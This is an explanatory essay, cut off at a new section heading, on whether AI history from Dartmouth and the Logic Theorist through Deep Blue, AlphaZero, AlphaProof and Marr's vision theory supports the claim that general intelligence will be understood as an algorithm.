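# Does the history of AI support the claim that general intelligence will be reverse-engineered into an algorithm?

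## The claim and what would make it true

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people do with their minds, such as playing chess, recognising a face or following a conversation. Some AI researchers think that people will one day understand human general intelligence well enough to write it down as an algorithm, a finite, exact procedure that a computer can carry out step by step. General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across very different domains, including unfamiliar ones, whether or not conscious experience comes with it.

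One argument that general intelligence will be reverse-engineered into an algorithm comes from history. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to turn one mental ability after another into a computational method, and they have often succeeded, so perhaps the rest will follow. Reverse-engineering the mind means starting from a system that already works and finding the procedure it uses, in a form that people can state and reuse. How much evidence the history of these attempts (the record, for short) can provide depends on exactly what researchers are predicting, and the best-known statements of the claim differ on this.

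### From Dartmouth to "Probably"

In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues proposed that ten men spend two months of the following summer studying artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) based the study on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough to make a machine simulate it. On this view, people would first describe intelligence and then build the machine from that description. The researchers acknowledged that the computers of the day might lack the speed and memory to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the major obstacle was that people did not know how to write the programs.

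They speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, but admitted that nobody had formulated this idea precisely or worked out examples. The 1955 conjecture did not rest on past successes, because there were hardly any. They claimed only that the descriptions were possible "in principle", and did not predict who would find them or when.

Nate Soares cites the history of AI in *Four Background Claims*, a 2015 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. He is answering the objection that the algorithms behind general intelligence may be so complex that nobody will manage to program them for many centuries. His main reply is that human intelligence evolved too quickly to be very complicated, and he adds the previous few decades of AI research as further evidence. Based on both,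 he thinks intelligence looks like "something we will be able to comprehend and program into machines". He mentions AI research only twice, in passing, and names no program.

Soares also assumes that general intelligence is a single thing that can be understood. The economist Robin Hanson has argued for versions of the opposite view, that people have separate special-purpose modules and no general ability on top of them. Soares finds this implausible because people readily master fields that were utterly foreign to their ancestors, but he grants that general intelligence presumably consists of several faculties and the interactions between them. The history of AI is relevant to his claim only because of this concession. If intelligence has parts, researchers can try decomposition, which means splitting an ability into pieces simple enough that each can be carried out by a procedure, and every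 piece they finish counts as progress. They would still have to explain the interactions.

Ten years later, Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky answered "Probably" to the question *Is intelligence understandable in principle?* in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their longer discussion, *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, gives four reasons. First, past claims that something lies beyond science have a very poor track record. Second, intelligence shows regularities, since much the same genes that let people chip handaxes also let them invent nuclear reactors. Third, a great deal about human thought lies between the single neuron and everyday talk of motives, and nobody has described it yet, though it ought to be describable. Fourth, researchers already understand some parts of intelligence, such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than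 another, for which there are exact theories, and the workings of the chess computer Deep Blue, which programmers wrote by hand and can therefore inspect line by line.

Recent decades of AI research helped Soares's case in 2015, but they support it much less here. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the field has lately advanced by finding ways to "grow" AI systems, while attempts to understand intelligence itself hit dead ends for years. They are not even sure that a complete and short description of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could exist. They still think that intelligence has principles, and they compare it to fire. Nobody can say which fragment of a burning log will become the first ember to float off, but people know what fire is and why it happens, and can make and control it. This comparison suggests a sensible standard, that understanding intelligence means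 knowing its principles, which people can do without being able to predict every detail of a particular mind.

### Building, understanding and the brain

These statements run together three claims that can come apart.

1. The building claim: some computer program will eventually have general intelligence, whether or not anyone understands how it works.
2. The understanding claim: people will eventually be able to state the principles and procedures that produce general intelligence.
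3. The brain claim: researchers will eventually recover the procedures that the human brain itself uses.

A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person, and engineers can state exactly how it does so. Neither fact explains how a person's brain multiplies 17 by 6. For multiplication, then, the building claim and the understanding claim both hold, but the brain claim is still open.

People can also build something before they understand it. In *MIRI's Approach*, another post from the summer of 2015, Soares describes an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, and used a genetic algorithm to design it. The algorithm varies candidate designs at random and keeps the better ones. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks of the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer,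 ignoring the capacitors that a human designer would have relied on. The explanation came after the search had found a working device. In chess, by contrast, Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play in 1950, and Soares counts forty-six years from that paper to Deep Blue.

The three claims support one another in only one direction, from the brain to understanding to building. If researchers recover the brain's procedures in a form they can state, the brain claim and the understanding claim are both true, and somebody with a fast enough computer can then program those procedures. A list of what machines can now do is, on its face, a list of successes at building, and it takes a further argument to get from there to understanding, let alone to the brain.

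Soares in 2015 seems to have held all three. He thought it would be hard to complete a brain emulation, a working software copy of a brain, before someone "reverse-engineers the algorithms used by the brain" and puts them into a program. In the discussion below his post, a commenter defending MIRI's approach imagined meeting a programmer from the future who can build a general intelligence, and asking how the system forms its model of the world. The commenter strongly expected the programmer to explain how to set the system up, what data to feed it, and even what it looks like when the system discovers general relativity. The other possible reply was that the programmer does not know either, because the system is just a big neural network that was trained for a long time. Either programmer would make the building claim true, but only the one who could explain the system would make the understanding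 claim true.

### Three levels of explanation

The neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to specify what such a walk-through must contain. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels at which we must understand any information-processing device, and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

The top level describes what the device computes and why. The cash register adds because addition fits what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Buying an item and returning it for a refund should leave the customer where they started. Marr notes that these conditions define addition mathematically. Multiplication would fail because a single free item would reduce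 the whole bill to zero.

The middle level concerns how the device computes the function. The designer has to choose a way of writing numbers and a procedure that works on numbers written that way. To add 27 and 15 in decimal, the device adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1. It then adds 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4, so the answer is 42. Binary addition computes the same function by different steps. The numbers are written as 11011 and 1111, a carry occurs whenever a column reaches two, and the answer is 101010.

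The bottom level is the hardware, which in the register consists of wires and transistors. But a child who adds with a pencil from right to left, carrying when necessary, may be following the same algorithm.

The building claim requires only a device that gets the top-level function right. The understanding claim requires people to know the function and at least one procedure for computing it. The brain claim requires the particular procedure that brains use, which good performance alone cannot identify because many procedures can usually compute the same function. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of choosing the best of several options, where a person might calculate the expected value of each, follow a rule of thumb, or imagine a few outcomes and average them. In vision, Marr and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for matching the images from the two eyes,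 one in 1976 and one in 1979, both based on the same theory of what has to be worked out from those images. Perceptual experiments convinced them that the brain does not use the 1976 algorithm and that the 1979 one is roughly right.

Marr also complained that people in AI had for far too long mistaken a program that performs a task for a theory of the task. One symptom was that often the only way to find out whether a program could handle a given case was to run it. This suggests a rough test of understanding, which is whether someone can predict, at least in many cases, what a system will do and where it will fail.

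The top level of Marr's scheme is hard to apply to general intelligence. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that this level includes the reason why a system needs to compute its function, which investigators have to look for in the system's environment and tasks. For a cash register, that reason can be found in the shop, but for general intelligence there is only an informal description. Soares conceded this in the MIRI post, saying that if people knew exactly what general intelligence was, they would be better able to program it. Some philosophers of neuroscience object to the scheme itself because they think explanations of the brain have to cut across the levels. Their objection is about how to study brains, and the levels are still useful for sorting out what someone is claiming.

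### Learning rules and learned programs

A cash register runs one procedure, which a person designed. A system that learns involves two, the procedure that does the learning and the procedure that is learned. It is easy to assume that people who understand the first also understand the second.

The learning rule is the short, human-written procedure that adjusts the system from data or reward. Take a neural network that has to recognise objects in photographs. It is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights. During training the computer feeds in a photograph, works out the network's answer, and compares it with the right one to get a measure of error, *L*. It then changes every weight *w* a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

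*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The derivative ∂*L*/∂*w* measures how fast the error grows as that weight grows, and *η* sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this update over many photographs. The learned program, which no person wrote, is whatever the network computes with its final weights.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network able to learn to recognise objects. Researchers understand those lines and teach them to students, but Lillicrap and Kording call their understanding of the same network after training "massively more shallow". The same contrast holds for language models. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program that trains and runs a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT. Julio, in *Demystifying AI*, describes it as a single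 file of about 200 lines. Karpathy, in *Micro-GPT art project by Andrej Karpathy*, calls the file "the complete algorithm" and everything else "just efficiency". That is a fair description of what a person has to write, but someone who understands all 200 lines still cannot tell from them how a trained network produces its next word.

Even complete measurements of a system do not by themselves explain how it works. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) observes that researchers know every connection in an artificial network, the behaviour of every unit, the learning rule and the entire training history. They still have to work out from this information how the network does what it does.

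*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of networks that recognise images, reports a proposal to describe a network by its architecture, the quantity that training optimises and the learning algorithm. Under this proposal, the specific computations emerge from these three and need no separate description. The review presents this as not quite satisfactory and suggests that shorter descriptions of the trained network may exist. It cites a finding that one could guess as many as 95% of a model's weights from the remaining 5%. It also notes that the training data, which is not part of any learning rule, is far from compact.

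Lillicrap and Kording are more doubtful about short descriptions. They argue that unbeatable play at the board game Go needs many rules, and that after any small number of them, the remaining rules still carry a lot of information about how to play better. A short summary of a strong player would therefore be an exact description of a weaker one. They conjecture that brains are similar, with rules of development and learning that are far easier to understand than the results. If they are right, the understanding claim could come true in only a limited sense, with people able to state the learning rule that produces general intelligence but not how the resulting system solves problems.

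Without such a distinction, the claim is nearly empty. A trained network is already an algorithm, a finite list of simple arithmetical operations that a computer carries out in order. If a network had general intelligence, a printout of its weights and formula would be an algorithm for general intelligence, but having the printout would not help anyone understand it. (According to the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, researchers in the 1980s sometimes printed out a network's weights and studied them until they found what was going wrong, but those networks were small enough for that.) So the claim has content only if it is about what people will come to understand or which abilities programs will reach.

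### Four questions for each case

Every success in the record has the same ambiguity. A computer may be able to do a task because people worked out how to do it, or because a search got lucky. Four questions distinguish the two cases.

1. Did machines reach the ability? A yes supports the building claim and, taken alone, little else.
2. Did the method come from analysing how people do it? The argument from history assumes that studying the mind is what produced the successes. Where a method came from pure mathematics, or out of training on data, the success shows that a machine can have the ability, and says much less about whether analysing minds pays off.
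3. Can people state how it works? For a system that learns, one has to ask this twice, about the learning rule and about the learned program.
4. Did the method carry over to other abilities? General intelligence covers many domains, so a method that works on one task and stops there may explain very little of it, however well people understand the method.

The cash register is an easy test case. It adds by carrying digits, a procedure that people use too, and engineers can state every step. Nobody had to study minds to discover the procedure, because it was already in schoolbooks. Knowing how to add has also not enabled anyone to work out how to recognise a face.

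## Solving problems by search: from the Logic Theorist to chess and Go

Unlike someone adding up a bill, someone proving a theorem or choosing a chess move cannot tell in advance which steps will work and has to try some out. AI's oldest method for such problems is search, in which a program generates possible steps, checks where they lead, and continues until it finds a solution or runs out of time. Researchers still use search seventy years later. The first programs guided it with rules of thumb that resembled human ones, while the strongest game-playing programs now rely on neural networks trained on the programs' own games.

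### The Logic Theorist

In 1955 and 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems about "not", "or" and "if ... then". They took the theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Whitehead and Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. A computer could in principle prove each theorem by listing the consequences of the axioms until the theorem appeared, but the list grows too fast for this to be practical.

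The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem instead. To prove B, it looked for a known result of the form "if A then B" and then tried to prove A. To prove "if A then C", it looked for "if A then B" and tried to prove "if B then C". It also tried to turn a known theorem into the one it needed by substituting expressions for variables. Such rules of thumb, which often shorten a search but do not guarantee success, are called heuristics. The first report on the program, *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956), described its heuristics as similar to those researchers had observed in people.

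According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems and found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85. Newell (1958) and his co-authors drew a lesson for psychology from the program. They wrote that people had thought problem solving mysterious because nobody understood how sequences of simple processes could add up to it, and that a program now showed how.

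The program's success did not show that people prove theorems the way it did, or that a machine has to. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that used a systematic procedure from mathematical logic and was not designed to imitate human reasoning. It proved all the theorems of this kind in *Principia*, more than 200, in under three minutes of computing.

### Means-ends analysis

The General Problem Solver (GPS), which followed in about 1957, has a better claim to have come from studying people. Newell and Simon (1975) recalled in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* that many ideas for its basic mechanisms came from careful analysis of what people said while thinking aloud about a problem. Simon and Newell's *Human Problem Solving* describes the research strategy as a cycle of writing a program, comparing its behaviour with records of people, and revising it. In a 1961 paper, they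 compared a student's remarks on a logic problem with the steps GPS took on the same problem. Much of the sequence matched, but the student considered two forms of one rule together, while GPS considered them one after the other.

GPS works mainly by means-ends analysis. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an action that reduces it. If something prevents the action, the program makes removing that obstacle a new goal and handles it in the same way.

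The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. It has three pegs, A, B and C, with three discs stacked on A in order of size, the largest at the bottom. The player must move all the discs to C, one at a time, without ever placing a disc on a smaller one.

The most important difference is that the large disc is on A and should be on C. Moving it would remove the difference, but the other two discs are on top of it. They cannot wait on C, because the large disc has to go there, so the program sets itself the subgoal of getting the medium disc to B. The small disc is in the way of that, too. It cannot wait on B, where the medium disc has to go, so it must go to C. This is a legal move, and the program can start:

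1. Move the small disc from A to C.
2. Move the medium disc from A to B.
3. Move the small disc from C to B, because it now blocks C for the large disc.
4. Move the large disc from A to C, which removes the most important difference.
5. Move the small disc from B to A, to free the medium disc.
6. Move the medium disc from B to C.
7. Move the small disc from A to C.

No solution is shorter. A tower of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the same reasoning produces them.

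There is some evidence that people do something similar. Goldwater notes in lecture slides on cognitive modelling that people struggle more at some points of a problem than at others, and that these are not necessarily the points with the most choices, so a program that blindly tries every option is a poor model of how people solve problems. But people do not start with the recipe above. *Tower-noticing triggers strategy-change in the Tower of Hanoi* (Ruiz and Newell, 1989) models how they begin with guided trial and error and only later acquire the recursive strategy, in which moving a tower means first moving the smaller tower on top of it. In 1991 Simon wrote that "How people solve problems is no great mystery". He had a good case for puzzles with clear rules, which are one of the few areas where the record supports the brain claim, at least for the steps that people can report.

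### Why the General Problem Solver did not become general

GPS kept its problem-solving method separate from its information about any particular task, which was supposed to make it general. But a person had to supply that information. For the Tower of Hanoi, the person had to describe the pegs and discs, the legal moves, the possible differences between two states, and which moves affect which differences. The person also had to tell GPS that the large disc matters most, which is much of the insight the puzzle requires. The program's manual, *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963), accordingly specifies each task environment separately.

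In *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, Ernst and Newell (1967) examined how to describe tasks to the General Problem Solver (GPS). In a book two years later, they reported that GPS could handle eleven kinds of task, including symbolic integration and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Each was a small, exact problem that a person had already put into a suitable form.

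Finding that form can be the hard part. Newell and Simon gave the example of a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, and asked whether 31 tiles, each covering two adjacent squares, could exactly cover the 62 squares left. A program that tried every arrangement would take practically for ever. But each tile covers one black square and one white one, and the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves more squares of one colour than the other, so no arrangement works. Someone who thinks of the colours can solve the problem with hardly any search. Newell and Simon called the discovery of such representations "largely unexplored territory", and they said much the same of how a system sets up a problem space, meaning the possible states and moves, in a new situation. A general intelligence has to do this constantly, and GPS could not do it at all.

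The number of possible move sequences also grows exponentially with their length. If every state allows *B* moves, there are *Bᴰ* sequences of *D* moves. With ten moves per state and twenty steps, that makes 10²⁰ sequences, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years. Means-ends analysis greatly reduces the search when the differences between the current state and the goal indicate which moves to make, as in the Tower of Hanoi, but in most real problems they do so only some of the time. According to an extract from a textbook published by Taylor & Francis, GPS solved simple problems but did not scale up because of this exponential growth.

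The psychologist John Anderson (1993) still regarded means-ends analysis as the main way problem solving organises human thought, but he argued that research on problem solving would have achieved more if it had incorporated ideas from learning theory.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon nevertheless drew a very general conclusion from this work. Their physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They defined such a system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns that can combine into expressions, and processes that create, change and delete those expressions. An expression can stand for an object, which allows the machine to act on the object or respond to it. It can also stand for a process that the machine can carry out. An ordinary computer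 with a suitable program is a physical symbol system.

The two halves of this hypothesis bear on different claims. If symbol systems are sufficient, a large enough one can have general intelligence, which is the building claim plus a statement of what kind of program to build. If they are necessary, people are symbol systems too, which brings the hypothesis close to the brain claim. Neither half supplies an algorithm. Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease. Doctors who accept germ theory know what kind of cause to look for, but not which germ causes a given illness. Newell and Simon also denied that there is any single "intelligence principle".

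Their evidence came from twenty years of programs and psychological models, and from the lack of any rival theory specific enough to test. They admitted that few programs worked at expert level and that machines were far worse than people at seeing, understanding speech and moving about. Trained neural networks have since provided a rival, and their weights do not obviously stand for anything. Counting the numbers inside a network as symbols would save the hypothesis, but would reduce it to little more than the claim that a computer can be intelligent.

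### Minimax and alpha-beta

Chess has exact rules and a clear test of success, so it suits search well. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon estimated that the game has about 10¹²⁰ lines of play, too many for any machine to follow to the end. He proposed that a program instead look a few moves ahead and score each resulting position. His example formula counted 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement.

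To choose a move from these scores, the program uses minimax, an idea from the mathematical theory of games. It assumes that White will pick the move with the highest score and that Black will answer with the reply that leaves White the lowest. Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each:

| White's move | Scores for White after each of Black's replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
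| A | 4, 7, 5 | 4 |
| B | 2, 9, 6 | 2 |
| C | 6, 8, 5 | 5 |

Move B might lead to a 9, but Black would never allow it. White should play C, which brings at least 5 whatever Black does.

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move with less work. After examining A, the program has established that White can get 4. Black's first reply to B scores 2, so B is worth at most 2 to White, and the program skips the other two replies. It has to examine all three replies to C, so it scores seven positions instead of nine. If it had started with C, it could have dropped both A and B after one reply each and scored only five. In deeper trees the program keeps two bounds. Alpha is the score White can already guarantee, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to. The program abandons a line as soon as the two cross.

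Alpha-beta saves the most work when the program examines good moves first. With 35 moves in each position, a program that looks eight half-moves ahead (four by each player) faces 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion, final positions. With the best possible ordering, alpha-beta reduces this to about 3 million, or roughly twice 35⁴. A program with good ordering can therefore look nearly twice as far ahead for the same effort. But the number of positions still grows exponentially with depth, and someone still has to write the scoring formula.

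### Deep Blue and human masters

Newell and Simon counted it among the important empirical findings of computer chess that brute-force search had come to look much less promising. Yet in May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½, largely through search. Almost forty years earlier, Simon and Newell had forecast that a computer would be champion within ten years.

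Campbell, Hoane and Hsu described the machine in *Deep Blue* (2002). It used 480 special-purpose chess chips and examined an average of 126 million positions per second during the match. Its scoring formula drew on about 8,000 features of a position, and the team worked with grandmasters on its openings and play. Deep Blue searched forcing lines more deeply than others, so "brute force" doesn't quite describe it, though its selectivity was very different from a person's.

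The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked players, several of them grandmasters, to think aloud while they chose a move. In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1965, from a Dutch original of 1946), he reported that grandmasters considered better moves than good club players did, but not many more of them, and did not look much further ahead. Newell and Simon estimated that a grandmaster seldom explores more than a hundred branches.

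Chase and Simon looked for the source of this economy in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. At the first attempt the master placed about sixteen pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon had only three subjects, and later experiments found that masters keep a small advantage even with random positions, but the main result has held up. Masters do better because they recognise configurations they have met before, not because they have better memories in general. These configurations also suggest moves to them. Newell and Simon estimated that master-level play takes roughly 50,000 such patterns.

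Deep Blue therefore reached the ability by a different method, and its victory is poor evidence that studying minds helps in building AI. John McCarthy, one of the four who had proposed the Dartmouth project, complained about this in *AI as Sport*, a 1997 book review in *Science*. People had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists experiment on. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies for racing. He said this would have produced some science, but mostly very fast flies. He wanted tournaments that strictly limited the programs' computing power, so that researchers would have to win with better ideas.

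McCarthy's complaint is a fair one about the understanding claim. Everyone on the team could explain how Deep Blue worked, but they learned hardly anything from that about how to recognise a promising move at a glance. The complaint does not weaken the building claim.

### AlphaZero: search with a trained network

Deep Blue's method was poorly suited to Go. A position typically allows around 250 moves, so even perfectly ordered alpha-beta would have to score billions of positions to look eight half-moves ahead. The stones are also all alike, so nobody could write a good scoring formula by counting pieces. The company DeepMind replaced the formula with a neural network. Its program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and no human games.

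AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two things, a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. At first the weights are random and both outputs are useless. To choose a move, the program runs through the tree of possible continuations many times, adding a position on each run. At every branching point it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

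Here *s* is the position, and *Q* is the average of the network's estimates for the positions the search has reached through move *a*. *P* is the probability the network gave the move, *N*(*s*) is the number of times the search has passed through the position, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times it has tried the move there, and *c* sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried.

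During training the program makes 800 such runs for each move and tends to play the moves it has tried most often. After the game, the learning rule adjusts the weights to bring the network's estimate of the winner closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the share of runs that each move received. Because the search looks ahead, those shares are usually a better guide than the network's initial probabilities. The network therefore gets better at predicting what a search would find, which makes later searches stronger.

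*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) reports the results for AlphaZero. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. The same algorithm also beat the leading programs in shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, although each game needed its own training run and produced its own network.

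AlphaZero is closer to the human masters than Deep Blue was, in that recognition replaces much of the search. Ruoss and colleagues took this further in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They trained a network on positions that Stockfish had evaluated, and it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess without looking ahead. So Chase and Simon seem to have been right that recognition can make a player very strong. But nobody built these networks by writing down the 50,000 patterns, and anyone who wants to know what patterns they use has to study the trained networks.

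### Chess concepts inside the network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero's network represents concepts that people already use, such as material, king safety and whether a player threatens mate. They took most of these concepts from Stockfish's hand-written scoring formula. They recorded the activity in each layer of the network for a large set of positions from human games. For each concept, they then fitted a weighted sum of this activity to the concept's value and checked how well the sum predicted that value in new positions. They repeated this for versions of the network saved at different points in training.

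The researchers could read off many of the human concepts with good accuracy, and most of these appeared within the first tens of thousands of training steps, out of a million. Material became important early, king safety and mobility later. Their estimates of how much each piece contributed to the network's evaluation settled near the values in chess books. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, studied games between successive versions of the network and described a similar progression.

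These results are encouraging because AlphaZero was not trained on human games. But detecting a concept in the network's activity does not prove that the network uses it to choose moves. The method also finds only concepts that people already have, so it cannot explain why AlphaZero plays better than they do.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues tried to identify the rest. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero's search selected with inferior ones it had also explored, and looked for directions in the network's activity that separated the two. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and kept it only if an earlier, weaker version of the network improved after training on examples of it, and if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

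Then they tried to teach the surviving concepts to four leading grandmasters. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied similar puzzles together with AlphaZero's moves, and then solved new ones. All four did better in the last round than in the first, which suggests that people can learn new chess ideas from a network. But the study was small, with only a few dozen puzzles per player, and it had no control group, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The grandmasters also learned from examples, much as the network had, and none of them came away with a procedure for finding such moves that a programmer could write down.

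In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a very strong open-source Go program built along the lines of AlphaZero. The attacker won more than 97% of its games, mostly by getting KataGo to lose a large ring of stones that a human player would have protected. Human players could learn the method and win with it too. By the test Marr's complaint suggested, whether someone can say where a system will fail, people had not understood KataGo. They had years of strong play to study, but they found the weakness by training an attacker.

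### AlphaProof

DeepMind has since applied the combination to proving theorems, the Logic Theorist's original task. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. The "position" is whatever remains to be proved, a "move" is a command that transforms it, and the program wins when nothing remains. As in AlphaZero, a network proposes moves and estimates how promising a position is, and a tree search explores the moves. Unlike in chess, a single move may split the goal into several parts, all of which the program must prove.

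AlphaProof's network is a language model that trained first on code and mathematical text, and then on proofs that people had written in Lean, so it did not start from the rules alone. For the main training, Hubert and colleagues used another model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. They published the method in *Nature* in November 2025 as *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

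At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. One of these was the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. Together with a second program for geometry it reached 28 of 42 points, the level of a silver medal. It had far more time than the students, up to three days for a problem, and during this time it generated variants of the hard problems and trained on them. People had also translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, so the encoding that GPS required had not quite gone away. (Language models that write their proofs in ordinary English have since reached gold-medal level.)

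Anyone with a copy of Lean can verify AlphaProof's proofs line by line, but understanding a proof doesn't explain how the program found it. It is as hard to tell why the network proposed one step rather than another as it is with AlphaZero.

### The four questions

| | GPS | Deep Blue | AlphaZero | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did machines reach the ability? | Only for small puzzles and proofs | Yes, at the level of the world champion | Yes, well above human level | Yes, for many contest problems |
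| Did the method come from analysing people? | Largely | Only the chess knowledge in its scoring formula | No | No, though it trained on human mathematics |
| Can people state how it works? | Yes | Yes | The search and the learning rule, but only fragments of the learned program | The same, though people can check its proofs |
| Did the method carry over? | To eleven kinds of task, each encoded by hand | Hardly beyond similar games | To other games and to proofs, with new training each time | Within formal mathematics so far |

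The argument from history requires a method that researchers took from human thought, can state in full and could apply to more than one task. GPS comes closest, but it was also the weakest of the four programs. The later programs were strong because of fast hardware or training. A search method and a learning rule, both short enough to teach in a lecture, carried over from Go to theorem proving, but a program still has to learn the skill itself afresh in each domain.

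All four programs also need an exact list of permitted moves and a reliable test of success, such as checkmate or a proof check in Lean. People rarely have these outside games and mathematics. Someone trying to settle a family quarrel or choose a career has to work out what the options are and what would count as a good result. Newell and Simon already regarded working out the options as an open problem in 1975, and better search does not solve it.

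## Seeing and handling objects

A chess program receives the position as a list of pieces and squares and returns its move as text. Someone playing at a real board has to see the pieces and pick one up, and both have proved harder to program than chess. Machines did not match people at naming objects in photographs until around 2015, almost twenty years after Deep Blue, and robots still cannot reliably handle unfamiliar objects.

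### The Summer Vision Project

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) was a plan for the summer workers of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Group to build "a significant part of a visual system". Their program would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". It would then describe the shape and surface of each region, and finally name the objects by matching them against a vocabulary of known ones.

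The goal for July was to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders with evenly coloured faces, against a plain background. August would add batteries and cigarette packs with writing on them, and then tools and cups. Papert decomposed the work into parts and assigned each to named people. One part measured colour and texture, another found regions where these stayed constant, and others traced the boundaries and cut them into segments. The system would then use written rules to recognise a cylinder, partly by a face with two parallel straight sides and two parallel curved ones.

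People often retell the story as MIT asking a student to solve vision in a summer. According to *50 years of computer vision*, a message on a University of California mailing list, Marvin Minsky later told a class that the group had not been so naive and had a specific early system in mind. The plan partly supports his account, since it asks for only part of a visual system and a fixed vocabulary. But expecting the system to work on cups and tools by the end of August was still far too optimistic. Three years later, *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) still described the group's work on vision in detail.

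### Marr's three stages

David Marr, whose levels of explanation the first section introduced, joined the same laboratory in the 1970s. He thought researchers should first establish what vision has to work out from an image. He proposed that it works out three descriptions, each computed from the one before.

1. The primal sketch records edges, lines and blobs. Marr and Ellen Hildreth, in *Theory of Edge Detection* (1980), blurred the image slightly and looked for the places where brightness changes fastest. They repeated this with more blur, which removes fine texture and leaves the large boundaries.
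2. The 2½-D sketch records how far away each visible point is and which way the surface faces there. The evidence comes from differences between the two eyes' images, from motion, and from shading and texture. The sketch covers only the side that faces the viewer, hence the odd name.
3. The 3-D model describes the whole object in a way that does not depend on the viewpoint, as an arrangement of roughly cylindrical parts. A person is first a single upright cylinder, then a head, trunk and limbs, then forearms, hands and fingers. To recognise an object, the system compares this arrangement with a stored catalogue.

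Some of this worked well. Marr and Poggio developed a theory of stereo vision, and Marr's colleague Shimon Ullman proved in 1979 that three views of four points on a rigid object are enough, under simple assumptions, to work out how the points are arranged in space. Engineers still use similar geometry to build three-dimensional maps from camera images.

The programme stalled on ordinary photographs of everyday objects. Shadows and printed patterns produce strong edges where no object ends, while a grey cat on a grey sofa may have no visible outline. Infinitely many scenes could also produce the same image, so every method for recovering surfaces relied on assumptions, such as smooth surfaces or uniform lighting, that real scenes often break. Errors at each stage carried over into the next. Nobody found a reliable way to extract the cylinders from a photograph, and many things, such as a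 bush or a crumpled newspaper, have no obvious cylinders.

By the 2000s, the best programs for recognising objects mostly skipped the second and third stages of Marr's theory and compared hand-designed summaries of small image patches. The theory had identified real problems that a visual system can solve, but programs could recognise a cup without solving them in the order Marr proposed.

### From cat cortex to convolutional networks

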